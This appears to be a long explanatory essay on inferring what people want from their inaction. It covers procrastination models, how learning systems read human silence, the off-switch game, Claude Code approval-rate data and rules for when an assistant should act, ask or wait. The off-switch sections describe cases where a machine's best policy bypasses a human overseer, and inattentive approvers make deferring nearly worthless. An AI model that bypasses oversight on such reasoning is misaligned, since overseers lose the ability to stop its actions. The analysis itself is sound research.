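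Heffetz and colleagues also point out that completion rates can fall between deadlines as people forget the task. A mixture of people can produce the same fall. If some always act on day one and everyone else waits for the last day, the rate drops to zero in between. To separate the causes, Heffetz and colleagues suggest looking for changes that affect only one of them. For example, a reminder sent at a random time should affect only people who have forgotten. For present bias, they suggest varying effort and money separately. Someone with a β of 0.8 would respond as strongly to a cut in today's effort worth £8 as to a £10 increase in a later penalty. However, effort is hard to measure, and few datasets contain this kind of variation.

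Abbring and colleagues study a related approach that uses circumstances affecting a choice's future consequences but not its immediate payoff. For sophisticated people, variation in these circumstances usually leaves only a few possible combinations of β and δ. In realistic samples, though, analysts can estimate the product βδ precisely but not β and δ separately, so they would know how much a person discounts the next period but not how much of that discounting is present bias. Abbring and colleagues suggest that demand for commitment may be more promising evidence.

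People's own forecasts can reveal naivety. After waiting on day one, a naive household with a β of 0.8 forecasts a 50 percent chance that it will file on day two, but the actual chance is 40 percent. Unbiased and sophisticated households both forecast correctly, so accurate forecasts do not rule out bias. Detecting the naive household's error reliably would take about 200 comparable forecasts, and optimism about how busy the next day will be could produce the same error. Heidhues and Strack suggest contracts that pay people depending on their later behaviour, which would give them a reason to reveal what they really expect.

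Changes of plan are weaker evidence of inconsistent preferences than they seem. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20 percent did when they could choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, study such experiments when people learn something between the two choices. If preferences have a single peak, the choices rule out consistent preferences only when people always reverse their earlier ranking of some pair of options, which rarely happens.

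In an example from the 2022 working-paper version, someone has a 20 percent chance of feeling overfull next week, in which case they will like the healthy snack 5 units more than the unhealthy one. Otherwise, they will like the unhealthy snack 1 unit more. An unbiased person choosing in advance picks the healthy snack, which is better by 0.2 units on average, but will switch 80 percent of the time. In another example, Strack and Taubinsky show that one set of choices about when to work can imply a β anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what people learn and when. Adding data on who accepts commitment contracts does not solve the problem. The same problem weakens the test of asking a household whether it would sign the tariff form in 30 days, since a household that says yes and later refuses may have had a busy day.

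They find that present bias can be measured when people can price the options in something whose value to them stays stable, such as money in the distant future. Suppose someone expects that £20 would make up for the effort of a task next month. Asked in advance, they would do it for £20 of far-off money, whether or not they are biased. On the day, an unbiased person would still ask for £20 on average, while someone with a β of 0.8 would ask for £25. Busy and quiet days average out, so the remaining gap measures the bias.

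More detailed data about behaviour can sometimes reveal both rewards and discounting. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, give conditions under which an automated investment adviser can infer a client's tastes and a general pattern of discounting. The adviser must know the client's entire optimal plan for spending and investing, which contains far more information than a date on a form. They also assume that the client attaches discount weights to fixed dates and so never revises the plan, which rules out procrastination.

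### The case for estimating bias anyway

Some economists accept that estimates of present bias depend on assumptions, but argue for judging those assumptions by how well they predict. In *Procrastination in the Field*, Martinez, Meier and Sprenger (2023) fitted models with and without present bias to the filing dates of about 22,000 taxpayers. The model with present bias fitted better, especially the sharp rise in filing just before the deadline. It also better predicted how people responded to the 2008 Stimulus Act, which changed the incentive to file and was not in the data used for fitting. Experimental measures of present bias were related to when people filed.

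This is a reasonable reply, because explanations that fit the same dates can predict different behavior once incentives change. In the three-day example, suppose the tax office adds a fine of 0.1, payable later, for each day of delay. The household with a β of 0.8 and evenly spread costs now files 42 percent of the time on day one and 48 percent on day two. The unbiased household with costs of 0, 0.5 or 1, which behaved identically before the fine, files 40 percent of the time on both days. With enough observations after the change, an observer could tell the two households apart.

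Such a test compares only the models that the analyst thought to include. In the 2017 working-paper version, Martinez and colleagues compare actual filing with a benchmark for exponential discounters. If that benchmark assumes the wrong distribution of costs, an unbiased model with a better distribution might predict just as well. After Heidhues and Strack circulated an early version of their paper, Martinez and colleagues used its method to check their estimates under other cost distributions. Heidhues and Strack accept that present bias may be a major reason for last-minute filing, but argue that filing dates alone cannot establish this.

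The experimental measures are valuable because they do not depend on the filing dates. A reward learner could use similar measures to form a prior for β, then use completion times to estimate the task's costs. It would still need to consider several cost distributions, because assuming the wrong one can distort its estimate of how unpleasant the task is even when its estimate of β is right.

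## When can a machine read silence as approval?

A household may leave a tariff form unsigned because it knows an assistance agent is about to make the switch and is letting the agent go ahead. Its inaction is then a response to what the agent is doing, and the agent has to work out whether the household approves, objects or hasn't noticed.

By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds that an action was right by a single ratio:

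P(silence if the action was right) ÷ P(silence if the action was wrong)

The ratio can be well above one, well below one or exactly one, depending on how the person tends to respond and whether they were paying attention.

### Teachers with different habits

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a learner around this ratio. In their model, a teacher watches a virtual agent act and judges whether the action was right, sometimes mistakenly. The teacher then responds or stays silent, and the probability of silence depends on whether they judged the action right or wrong.

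If a teacher stays silent after 80 percent of correct actions and 20 percent of wrong ones, silence is 4-to-1 evidence that an action was correct. If the teacher has the opposite habit, silence is equally strong evidence that it was wrong. The evidence is weaker when teachers misjudge actions. Loftin and colleagues estimated that volunteers did so about 8.5 percent of the time, which would lower the ratio to about 3 to 1.

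Their volunteers taught a cartoon dog to chase away a rat that could appear at any of 12 places around the screen. They could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Paid online workers did the same task, though for some of them the dog was a robot, a snake or an arrow. The researchers classified each session by whether the teacher responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the wrong ones:

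| Teacher's habit | What silence suggests | Volunteers, 227 sessions | Paid workers, 519 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to most actions, right or wrong | Little | 41% | 86% |
| Mostly rewards right actions | The action was wrong | 55% | 11% |
| Mostly punishes wrong actions | The action was right | 3% | 1% |
| Rarely responds | Little | 1% | 2% |

Silence therefore mainly meant approval in only 10 of 746 sessions. The volunteers were an unusual group, since the researchers recruited some of them from dog-training communities, where trainers often give treats for good behaviour and withhold them otherwise. But the paid workers rarely used silence as approval either. Both groups had set out to teach, which may make them give more feedback than someone who only wants a job done.

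A learner can work out during training what a particular teacher's silence means. Once explicit rewards and punishments have shown it the right action in some situations, it can check how often the teacher stayed silent after right and wrong actions there. It can then use those rates to interpret silence in other situations. In a study with 43 volunteers, a learner that did this mastered the whole task in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for a version that ignored silence.

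A learner that misjudges its teacher's habit can do worse than one that ignores silence. Loftin and colleagues simulated a teacher who mostly rewarded right actions in a larger task. The learner needed 65 steps on average to identify the goal when it knew the teacher's habit, 69 when it had to infer the habit, and 153 when it ignored silence. When it assumed that the teacher mostly punished wrong actions, it failed in most runs because it took every silence after a mistake as approval.

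Habits can also change partway through a session. In the first volunteer study, the habit changed between the first half and the second in about 15 percent of sessions, most often from mostly rewarding to responding to everything. One participant described tolerating mistakes while the dog was new to the task and punishing them later. Early on, silence after a mistake meant patience, so a learner that assumes a fixed habit would misread some of this person's silences.

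### Pac-Man and the meaning of silence

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, seems at first to show that silence usually means approval. Twenty-six people watched recorded games of Pac-Man and were asked to press one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. On average, they stayed silent 30 percent of the time. A learning algorithm then played 1,000 games using these responses and scored higher when it treated silence as "good".

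The researchers also told half the participants that the learner would take silence to mean a move was acceptable, and the other half that the move could have been better. Everyone then judged mirror images of the earlier recordings, so that the moves were the same but looked unfamiliar. Treating silence as "good" worked better even for participants told that it would count against a move.

Cederborg and colleagues point out that treating silence as approval may have helped by correcting a prior that was too low, even if the silence itself carried no information. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, far better than a random player would. A learner that marked every recorded move as good, whatever the participants did, outperformed one that marked every move as bad. If 80 percent of the moves were good and people were equally likely to stay silent after good and bad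 ones, a move that met with silence would still be good 80 percent of the time. But the algorithm started by giving each move only a 50 percent chance of being good.

Announcing what silence would mean did not help much either. On the harder of the two boards, the learner averaged 354 points without a teacher, 413 with teachers who had received no instructions about silence, and only 371 with teachers who believed silence would count as approval. Perhaps this last group left more good moves unmarked.

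### Good enough not to interrupt

Someone supervising a self-driving car has a different reason to stay silent, since they can take the wheel if something goes wrong. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, assume that the supervisor considers some combinations of situation and action good enough, and takes over as soon as the car leaves that range. Their learner estimates a cost for every action in every situation, and the supervisor's behaviour puts three constraints on those costs:

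- While the supervisor leaves the car alone, the cost of its actions is at or below a fixed threshold.
- Just before a takeover, the cost is above the threshold.
- During a takeover, the supervisor's own action costs less than any alternative.

Under the first constraint, silence shows only that the supervisor tolerated an action, not that they would have chosen it or that they prefer it to another tolerated action. The constraint also avoids the problem with the hourly log, where every extra hour of waiting strengthened the inferred dislike of signing. Once an action's estimated cost is below the threshold, further silence gives the learner no reason to lower it.

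Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything while a human supervised. They compared the method with a learner that copied the supervisor's takeovers but ignored the periods when the supervisor did not intervene, and with one that copied only full demonstrations.

| Learner | Steps under human control before it stopped colliding | Total steps | Jerkiness of the final steering |
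|---|---|---|---|
| Uses takeovers and silence | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Uses takeovers only | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Copies demonstrations | Still colliding after 1,680 | Still colliding after 1,680 | 0.0090 |

The supervisor's own jerkiness was 0.0114. The learner that used only takeovers stopped colliding sooner, but it weaved along the track because the supervisor's takeovers were mostly sudden swerves. The other learner could learn acceptable driving from the stretches when the supervisor did not take over. In simulation, where a program with a fixed threshold acted as the supervisor, the learner that used silence needed fewer samples than every other learner tested.

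In the simulations, a supervisor who tolerated almost everything gave the learner neither corrections nor demonstrations, and it failed to learn. A reviewer of the paper by Spencer and colleagues objected that real people cannot watch a robot constantly, and that their idea of "good enough" may shift as it improves. If a supervisor were distracted for a moment, the method would record that stretch of driving as satisfactory.

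### The unbroken vase

People also leave evidence about their preferences before a machine arrives. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its way. Because the vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around the room for some time, the robot can infer that she has been taking care not to break it.

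Their algorithm considers all the routes Alice could have taken that would result in the room's present state. For each candidate reward, it adds up the probabilities of those routes, then chooses the reward that makes the present state most likely, after allowing for a prior. Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which would break the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it would have had a 1 in 32 chance of surviving. If she always avoided it, it would certainly have survived, so finding it intact favours the hypothesis that she cares by 32 to 1. If neither route went near the vase, its survival would not be evidence either way.

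That last case caused the algorithm's one failure in the main tests. When the robot knew that Alice's route had never passed the vase, it inferred that she didn't care about the vase and broke it. In the other tests it learned to avoid a toy train, to collect apples after seeing two in a basket, and to put a battery in the train after observing that one battery was missing. Methods that penalise any change to the room could not learn to collect apples, because they don't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones.

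Jeon and colleagues describe the same inference as an implicit choice between possible states of the world. If nobody has walked on a carpet, people must have preferred it that way, so the robot should keep off it too. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea from small grids to simulated robots with moving joints. Its algorithm could reproduce a particular skill from a single snapshot of that skill.

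But a robot that finds an unsigned tariff form on a desk could likewise infer that the household wants it unsigned. Shah and colleagues model Alice with a version of the softmax rule, so their learner has the same difficulty with postponed tasks as standard IRL. Its inferences also depend on the robot's estimate of how long Alice has been there. If the estimate is too long, the robot becomes more confident that she wants the vase intact, which is harmless. But it also concludes that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted apples much, when she may just not have got round to picking more.

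### Leaving the off switch alone

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a machine benefits when a person's silence is informative. The machine is considering an action whose value to the person it does not know. It can bypass the person and act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to switch it off or let it proceed.

Suppose the machine assigns a 70 percent chance to the action being worth +1 to the person and a 30 percent chance to it being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, a rational person will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 on average. The machine gains 0.3 by leaving its off switch working. If the person does nothing, the machine learns that the action is good.

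Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is rational, and strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. When the machine's belief about the value follows a normal distribution and the person sometimes makes mistakes, the gain from waiting is:

variance of the belief × (average rise in the chance of permission per unit rise in value) − |mean of the belief| × (chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess)

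The first term is large when the machine is unsure and the person's decision tracks the action's value. If the decision has nothing to do with the value, the term is zero and waiting cannot help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

Rationality is not enough if the person cannot see what the machine sees. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant with a piece of code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, while the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely:

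| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a rational person with version 2.0 lets any code run, even legacy code, which fails, because running code is worth +2 on average. The assistant can then infer the operating system version from the person's silence, but nothing about the code, so it would be wrong to treat the silence as approval of that particular code.

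In this game, the assistant gets an average payoff of 1 if it always waits. It averages 1.75 if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, so its best policy sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information can make an assistant defer less. They also assume that asking carries no penalty, an assumption that earlier work had shown to be necessary for the original result.

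### How often people catch a bad action

All these methods depend on how likely the person is to object when something goes wrong. Suppose the prior probability that an action is fine is 0.7, and a watcher objects to every bad action they notice but never to a good one. Silence raises the probability to 0.96 if they notice 90 percent of actions, but only to 0.74 if they notice 20 percent. As with people who stay with a default, silence multiplies the odds that the action is fine by 1/(1 − *c*), where *c* is now the chance that the watcher catches a bad action.

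Recent data on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, suggest that the lower figure is closer to reality. Claude Code can show a prompt asking the user to approve a command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone does not show inattention. But in a test that a research vendor ran for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

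| Chance of catching a bad action | Silence multiplies the odds by | Probability the action is fine, starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 1.05 | 0.71 |

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. The testers were working in an artificial environment, so they may have cared less about damage than they would on their own projects. But they had to click to approve the command, whereas someone who stays silent may not even be looking at the screen. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and people would presumably catch subtle mistakes less often. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who wants more independent evidence for some of Anthropic's other safety claims, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real".

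Many users have stopped answering prompts. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users automatically approved every action in about 20 percent of sessions. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of that study, puts the figure at more than 40 percent for users with at least 750 sessions. If a user has approved everything in advance and is not watching, silence is equally likely after good and bad actions, so it carries no information.

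According to the same summary, users interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, with the rate rising from 5 percent to about 9 percent. Some experienced users may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when they see a problem, in which case their silence is better evidence of approval than a reflexive click. But the interruption rate does not show how many bad actions people missed, so a learner cannot put it into the formula.

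Repeated silence may add very little evidence beyond the first silence. If every user independently catches 13.6 percent of bad actions, ten silences about the same kind of action multiply the odds that it is fine by 4.3. If instead 13.6 percent of users catch everything and the rest catch nothing, ten silences from one user multiply the odds by only 1.16, the same as one silence would. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

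Inattention also weakens the machine's reason to wait in the off-switch game. In the example with values of +1 and −1, waiting gains 0.3 times the chance that the person catches a bad action. If that chance is 13.6 percent, the gain falls from 0.3 to about 0.04, so even a small penalty for interrupting the person would outweigh it. If the person also stopped more than about 6 percent of good actions by mistake, the machine would do better to act without waiting, even with no penalty for interrupting.

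Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. When the check does not block a command, that is much better evidence that the command is safe than a typical user's approval is. But the check mainly screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or reach outside the user's own environment, so the lack of a block is much weaker evidence that the user wanted the command.

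People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but a user who regularly rejects them is evidently reading at least some of them. A learner should therefore estimate attention separately for each kind of decision, and give more weight to an accepted plan than to the dozens of commands the same user approved while Claude Code carried it out.

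## Which wish should count when a person keeps postponing?

Suppose a learner has solved every problem described so far. It has learned that the household would save £1 a day for a year by switching tariff, that the paperwork feels as bad as losing £18, and that the household has a β of 0.9 and does not foresee its own present bias. It correctly predicts that the household will intend to sign tomorrow and, when tomorrow comes, will put the form off again. The learner still has to decide whether the plan or the reluctance reflects what the household wants, and more data about the household's behaviour won't help.

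Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, consider someone who prefers one option when choosing in advance and another when choosing on the day. One reason to trust the earlier choice is that distance protects it from lapses of self-control. But people may also over-intellectualise a reward from afar and appreciate it properly only in the moment, which is a reason to trust the later choice. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice cannot settle which choice should count. Asking the person in advance doesn't settle it either, because they would still be judging the reward from afar, as they did when they made the plan.

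### The long-run view and the agreement of selves

O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend the long-run view, which means setting β to 1. Signing on the first day then costs the household £18 and saves it £365, and each day of delay loses it £1. The household already takes this view of every day except the present one. On Monday it weighs Thursday and Friday equally, and it favours Thursday only when Thursday arrives. O'Donoghue and Rabin expect economists eventually to see long-run utility as the best single criterion, but they advise checking whether other criteria give the same answer.

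Critics object that judging by a person's earliest preferences is unfair to the same person later. One response is to treat the household as a series of selves, one for each day, and to count a change as an improvement only if every self gains, which economists call a Pareto criterion. On day one, signing feels like losing £18, while never signing feels like losing 0.9 × £365, or £328.50. On every later day, the household would rather have the paperwork done and the savings coming in. So all 365 selves agree that signing on day one is better than never signing, even though this household never signs. They disagree only about the date, because the day-one self would rather sign on day two, and the day-two self would rather have signed already.

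O'Donoghue and Rabin note that the two criteria often lead to the same conclusions. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) finds that judging by the first self's preferences is consistent with the Pareto criterion once there are enough selves, sometimes as few as three. *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis* (Asheim, 2008) applies a version of the Pareto criterion to procrastination and concludes that being partially naive makes people worse off.

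The calculation assumes that later selves don't care about the past. Bernheim and Rangel object that nobody can test such an assumption, because nobody can choose the past. The assumption makes little difference in the tariff example, since a later self that weighted every day of the year equally would also prefer to have signed.

Compensation can sometimes remove the remaining disagreement. Rasmusen (2012) shows that suppressing a vice can benefit every self if some of the person's future income goes to the present self. Suppose the tariff supplier pays the household £10 for signing today and takes it back tomorrow. Signing today then feels like losing £18 − £10 + 0.9 × £10 = £17, slightly better than the £17.10 for waiting. Tomorrow's self repays £10 instead of facing £18 of paperwork. But this works only if the household spends the £10 today and could not have borrowed it elsewhere. Rasmusen's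 model also rules out borrowing.

### Choices that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel's own criterion counts option A as better than option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the circumstances. It treats the time of choosing as one of those circumstances rather than dividing the person into selves, so if someone's advance choices and same-day choices conflict, neither option counts as better. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this criterion never ranks options in a circle, and that no other criterion can rank more pairs without overruling some of the person's choices.

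When people are present-biased, this caution makes it hard for an option with delayed benefits to count as better. The option must still be worth more when its future benefits are multiplied by β for every period of delay and its rival's are multiplied by β only once. Roughly, this is because a person making a series of decisions can be tempted afresh in every period. With a β of 0.95 per day and a δ of 1, a benefit that arrives in 30 days must be about 4.7 times as large as an immediate one to be unambiguously better. If it arrives in a year, it must be about 135 million times as large. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with such short periods, their criterion may be useful only for short-term procrastination and not for decisions such as saving for retirement.

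They therefore suggest ignoring choices based on a mistake about the available options. For example, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, and nobody infers that they are indifferent to being hit by a car. Evidence of a mistake has to come from something other than the choice, such as a test of what the person knew.

Wrong forecasts can count as mistakes too. A naive household thinks it is choosing between signing today and signing tomorrow, when its actual choice is between signing today and never signing. A learner could disregard the household's daily refusals because of this mistake alone, without claiming that the plan to sign is its truer wish. A sophisticated household that waits one day makes no such mistake, so its choice would still count.

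Another possibility is to count only choices that settle a whole plan at once. Bernheim and Rangel show that, for ordinary decisions about spending and saving, the best plan is then the one the person would choose at the first moment. If that moment is short, the result is close to the long-run view.

### Doubts about a rational inner self

Many economists who correct for bias assume that people have coherent wishes underneath their biases. Infante et al., in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumption has no known psychological basis. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, knowledge and self-control. If reasoning cannot establish whether cake or fruit is better, SuperReasoner can also take whichever is at the front without making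 an error, so removing Joe's limitations would reveal no hidden preference.

The same doubt applies to Peysakhovich's model of dieters, which treats the rewards of the slow, deliberate system 2 as what the dieters truly want. Infante et al. point out that deliberate thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and may mainly support it, so we can't assume it has coherent preferences of its own.

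Infante et al.'s objection is weaker when someone has made a plan and keeps breaking it, since Joe never had a plan about cake. They allow that a two-system model may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. *The Econ within or the Econ above* replies to their argument by defending the correction of preferences on the basis of structural rationality (coherence among a person's attitudes), which does not require an inner agent.

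The economist Robert Sugden, who helped to develop the objection, prefers a standard that doesn't depend on coherent preferences. *The Opportunity Criterion* (Sugden, 2004) proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. His *Opportunity and Preference Learning* describes a "responsible agent" who regards whatever they will want in future as their own wish, and so has no desire to restrict it. By this standard, the household should be able to sign on any day it wants to, and a binding deadline has no value. Sugden concedes that some people want outside constraints, for example against addictive products, and that the criterion may need amending for them. Students who ask for deadlines are a similar exception.

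### How much of the reluctance is a real loss

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, express much of this dispute as a single number, π. They first estimate an "as-if" cost, γ, which is the cost of leaving the default that would explain why people stay. The real loss to someone who leaves is π × γ, where π is between 0 and 1. π is 1 if leaving is exactly as unpleasant as people's behaviour suggests, and 0 if people stay only because they never thought about leaving. By the long-run standard, π equals β for a sophisticated person with present bias and 0 for a fully naive person who never acts. People's choices reveal γ, but π can't be inferred from them.

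A learner that ignored the tariff household's bias would infer that the paperwork costs the household at least £365 (γ). The actual cost is £18, so by the long-run standard the share of the inferred cost that is real (π) is at most 5 percent.

The best default depends on π. Suppose that out of 100 households, 60 prefer tariff A and 40 prefer tariff B. In each group, half would lose £50 by being on the wrong tariff and half would lose £150. Everyone acts as if switching costs £100, so only households that would lose £150 leave a default they don't like. A designer can make either tariff the default or require everyone to choose. The average loss per household is then:

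| π | A is the default | B is the default | Everyone must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10 | £15 | £0 |
| 0.1 | £12 | £18 | £10 |
| 0.125 | £12.50 | £18.75 | £12.50 |
| 0.5 | £20 | £30 | £50 |
| 1 | £30 | £45 | £100 |

Requiring a choice is the best policy when π is below 0.125 and the worst when π is above about 0.21. Above 0.125, the best policy is to make tariff A the default, which is the default that the fewest households leave. Households behave identically in every row, so the designer could not learn which row applies from any record of their choices.

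Goldin and Reck prove that requiring a choice is best when π is low enough and worst when it is high enough, except in special cases such as everyone wanting the same option. In their American pension data, the threshold is 8 percent of the as-if cost, or about $160 for the median employee. A sophisticated worker with a β of 0.5 is far above that threshold, while a fully naive worker is below it. The best policy may therefore depend on whether people foresee their own bias, and the timing of their actions may reveal little about that.

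Requiring a choice also becomes less attractive if people choose badly, for instance by saving too little. *Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller-Gastell, 2020) proves, under much weaker assumptions than earlier work needed, that the default fewest people leave is approximately the best one when leaving takes little effort. An employer who thinks bias keeps workers passive can add a fine for staying with the default and share the proceeds among all workers. But the best fine depends on how biased the employer thinks the workers are. A fine also suits only cases where the effort lies in the paperwork, because workers who don't yet know what they want might fill in the forms without really deciding, just to avoid the fine.

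### When the reluctance may be right

The household might have said it would switch to a greener tariff only because a neighbour was pressing it to, or it might have made the plan before learning that it had to move house. In both cases the reluctance is probably a better guide to what the household wants, and a learner that always infers preferences from the plan would be wrong. Self-determination theory distinguishes between goals that people endorse and goals they adopt under pressure. *Taking psychology seriously* uses this theory to argue that Sugden's focus on opportunity leaves out too much of what psychologists know about people.

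Plans can also underestimate effort. In the earlier example of Le Bouc and Pessiglione's model, delay shrinks effort more than reward. For someone with the same discount rates, filling in a form with a reward of 10 and an effort of 11 would be worth −1 today, but doing it in 30 days would look worth 4.9. This person would keep planning to do a task that isn't worth doing, and to an observer they would look just like someone who keeps postponing a worthwhile one.

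Those who think the plan should count can point out that people regret postponing, keep renewing their plans, and sometimes pay to commit themselves. A household that has renewed its plan 20 times has had 20 chances to drop it, and a promise made to please a neighbour would probably fade once the neighbour stopped asking. But people who underestimate the effort of a task when it is far off would also keep renewing their plans.

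Regret has a similar weakness, because people often feel it when the paperwork is no longer in front of them. It is more convincing when a household has just signed, still remembers the effort clearly, and wishes it had signed sooner.

Paying for commitment is better evidence because the person gives something up, but a purchase that looks like commitment may have another explanation. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, someone keeps buying snacks in small packets, although large ones are cheaper. The buyer may be trying to limit how much they eat, or may wrongly expect each time not to want many.

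A person can favour the present without inner conflict. Ericson and Laibson (2018) use the term "present-focused preferences" for a broad class of models that prioritise the present, and point out that such preferences need not involve inconsistency or a wish for commitment. If a household has always cared most about today and never planned otherwise, there is no abandoned plan for a learner to put ahead of the household's choices.

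### Reporting both readings

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* attributes the main difference between these approaches to the axiom each uses to infer from behaviour which preferences should count. A designer who builds in one reading therefore assumes something about value that the data cannot test.

A reward learner can instead report what follows from each reading. For the tariff household, it could store these values:

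| Comparison | With β set to 1 | With β at 0.9, as felt on day one |
|---|---|---|
| Signing today instead of never | Gain of £347 | Gain of £310.50 |
| Signing today instead of tomorrow | Gain of £1 | Loss of £0.90 |

The learner can then report with some confidence that the household would be better off signing than never signing, but that whether it should sign today depends on which view counts. When the learner knows γ but not π, it can follow Goldin and Reck and report the range of π for which each policy is best. For the 100 households, it would recommend making tariff A the default if at least an eighth of the apparent switching cost is real.

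Infante et al. accept fitting inconsistent choices to a simple model for practical use, which they call regularisation, as long as nobody presents the result as the person's hidden true preferences. A learner should therefore label its estimate "value with β set to 1", not "what the household really wants". It should also keep a record of the choices it excluded as mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel propose treating such choices as provisionally suspect, so that anyone who disagrees can put them back and see whether the conclusion changes.

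## What should an assistant do while the cause of inaction is uncertain?

An assistance agent cannot put off its decision until it knows why someone has done nothing, because leaving the person alone is also a decision. If it does nothing, a procrastinator loses the benefit of the task, but if it acts, it may go against the wishes of someone who was waiting on purpose. The agent needs a rule for when to act, ask or do nothing, though it can often choose well with only a rough idea of the cause.

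### Matching the help to the cause

| Cause of inaction | Help that fits | What that help does if the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate waiting | Leave the task alone | A procrastinator keeps losing the benefit |
| Forgetting | Send a plain reminder | Usually little harm, since a deliberate waiter can ignore it |
| Too many options | Shorten the list | May remove the option a torn person would have chosen |
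| Torn between options | Explain the trade-off and leave the choice open | Gives an overloaded person more to read |
| Procrastination | Do the first step, or offer a commitment | Hurries someone who had a good reason to wait |
| Indifference | Pick either option | Settles a question that a torn person cares about |

Offering a procrastinator more options is unlikely to help. In Peysakhovich's model, a dieter who finds it too hard to resist a donut at lunch would pay nothing to have a smoothie available as well, because they would eat the donut anyway. Similarly, a household avoiding paperwork has little use for a third tariff, but may accept an offer to fill in the form.

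When the assistant has little evidence about why a person hasn't acted, a reminder is a sensible first step because it does the least damage if the assistant guesses wrong. Acting on the person's behalf can do the most damage, so the assistant should be more confident about the cause before doing so.

### An appointment nobody has booked

Suppose a user has not booked a medical appointment. If they were procrastinating, booking it for them is worth +10. If they were waiting on purpose, booking it is worth −20. Leaving it is worth 0, and asking costs 1 in interruption but reveals the cause. Let p be the probability that the user was procrastinating. The average values are:

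- leave it: 0
- book it: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- ask, then do what the answer suggests: 10p − 1

Asking is better than leaving the appointment unbooked when p is above 0.10, and better than booking when p is below 0.95. At p = 0.5, asking is worth 4 and booking is worth −5. If the assistant cannot ask, it should book only when p is above two-thirds.

The range is wide, so an assistant that can ask does not need to know whether p is 0.3 or 0.8. This helps because timing alone cannot separate procrastination from sensible waiting. A question also reminds a user who had simply forgotten. However, the +10 assumes that the user's plan to book should count for more than their present reluctance, and the user's answer may not settle whether it should.

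More generally, if a wanted booking gains B, an unwanted one loses H and a question costs k, asking is best when p is between k/B and 1 − k/H. Other circumstances move these limits:

| Situation | Leave it if p is below | Book without asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| The user is busy, so a question costs 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The user can cancel a booking, at a cost of 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
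| The same, but users notice only 13.6% of unwanted bookings | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Booking closes today, and missing it costs a procrastinator 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with only a 50% chance of a reply in time | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The answer is wrong one time in five | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 40% of procrastinators say they are waiting on purpose | 0.17 | 0.79 |

If the user can cancel a booking, the assistant can reasonably make it with much less confidence that the user wants it, but only if the user will notice the booking. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, 13.6 percent of testers refused a dangerous command. If users notice unwanted bookings no more often than that, a cancel button hardly changes what the assistant should do.

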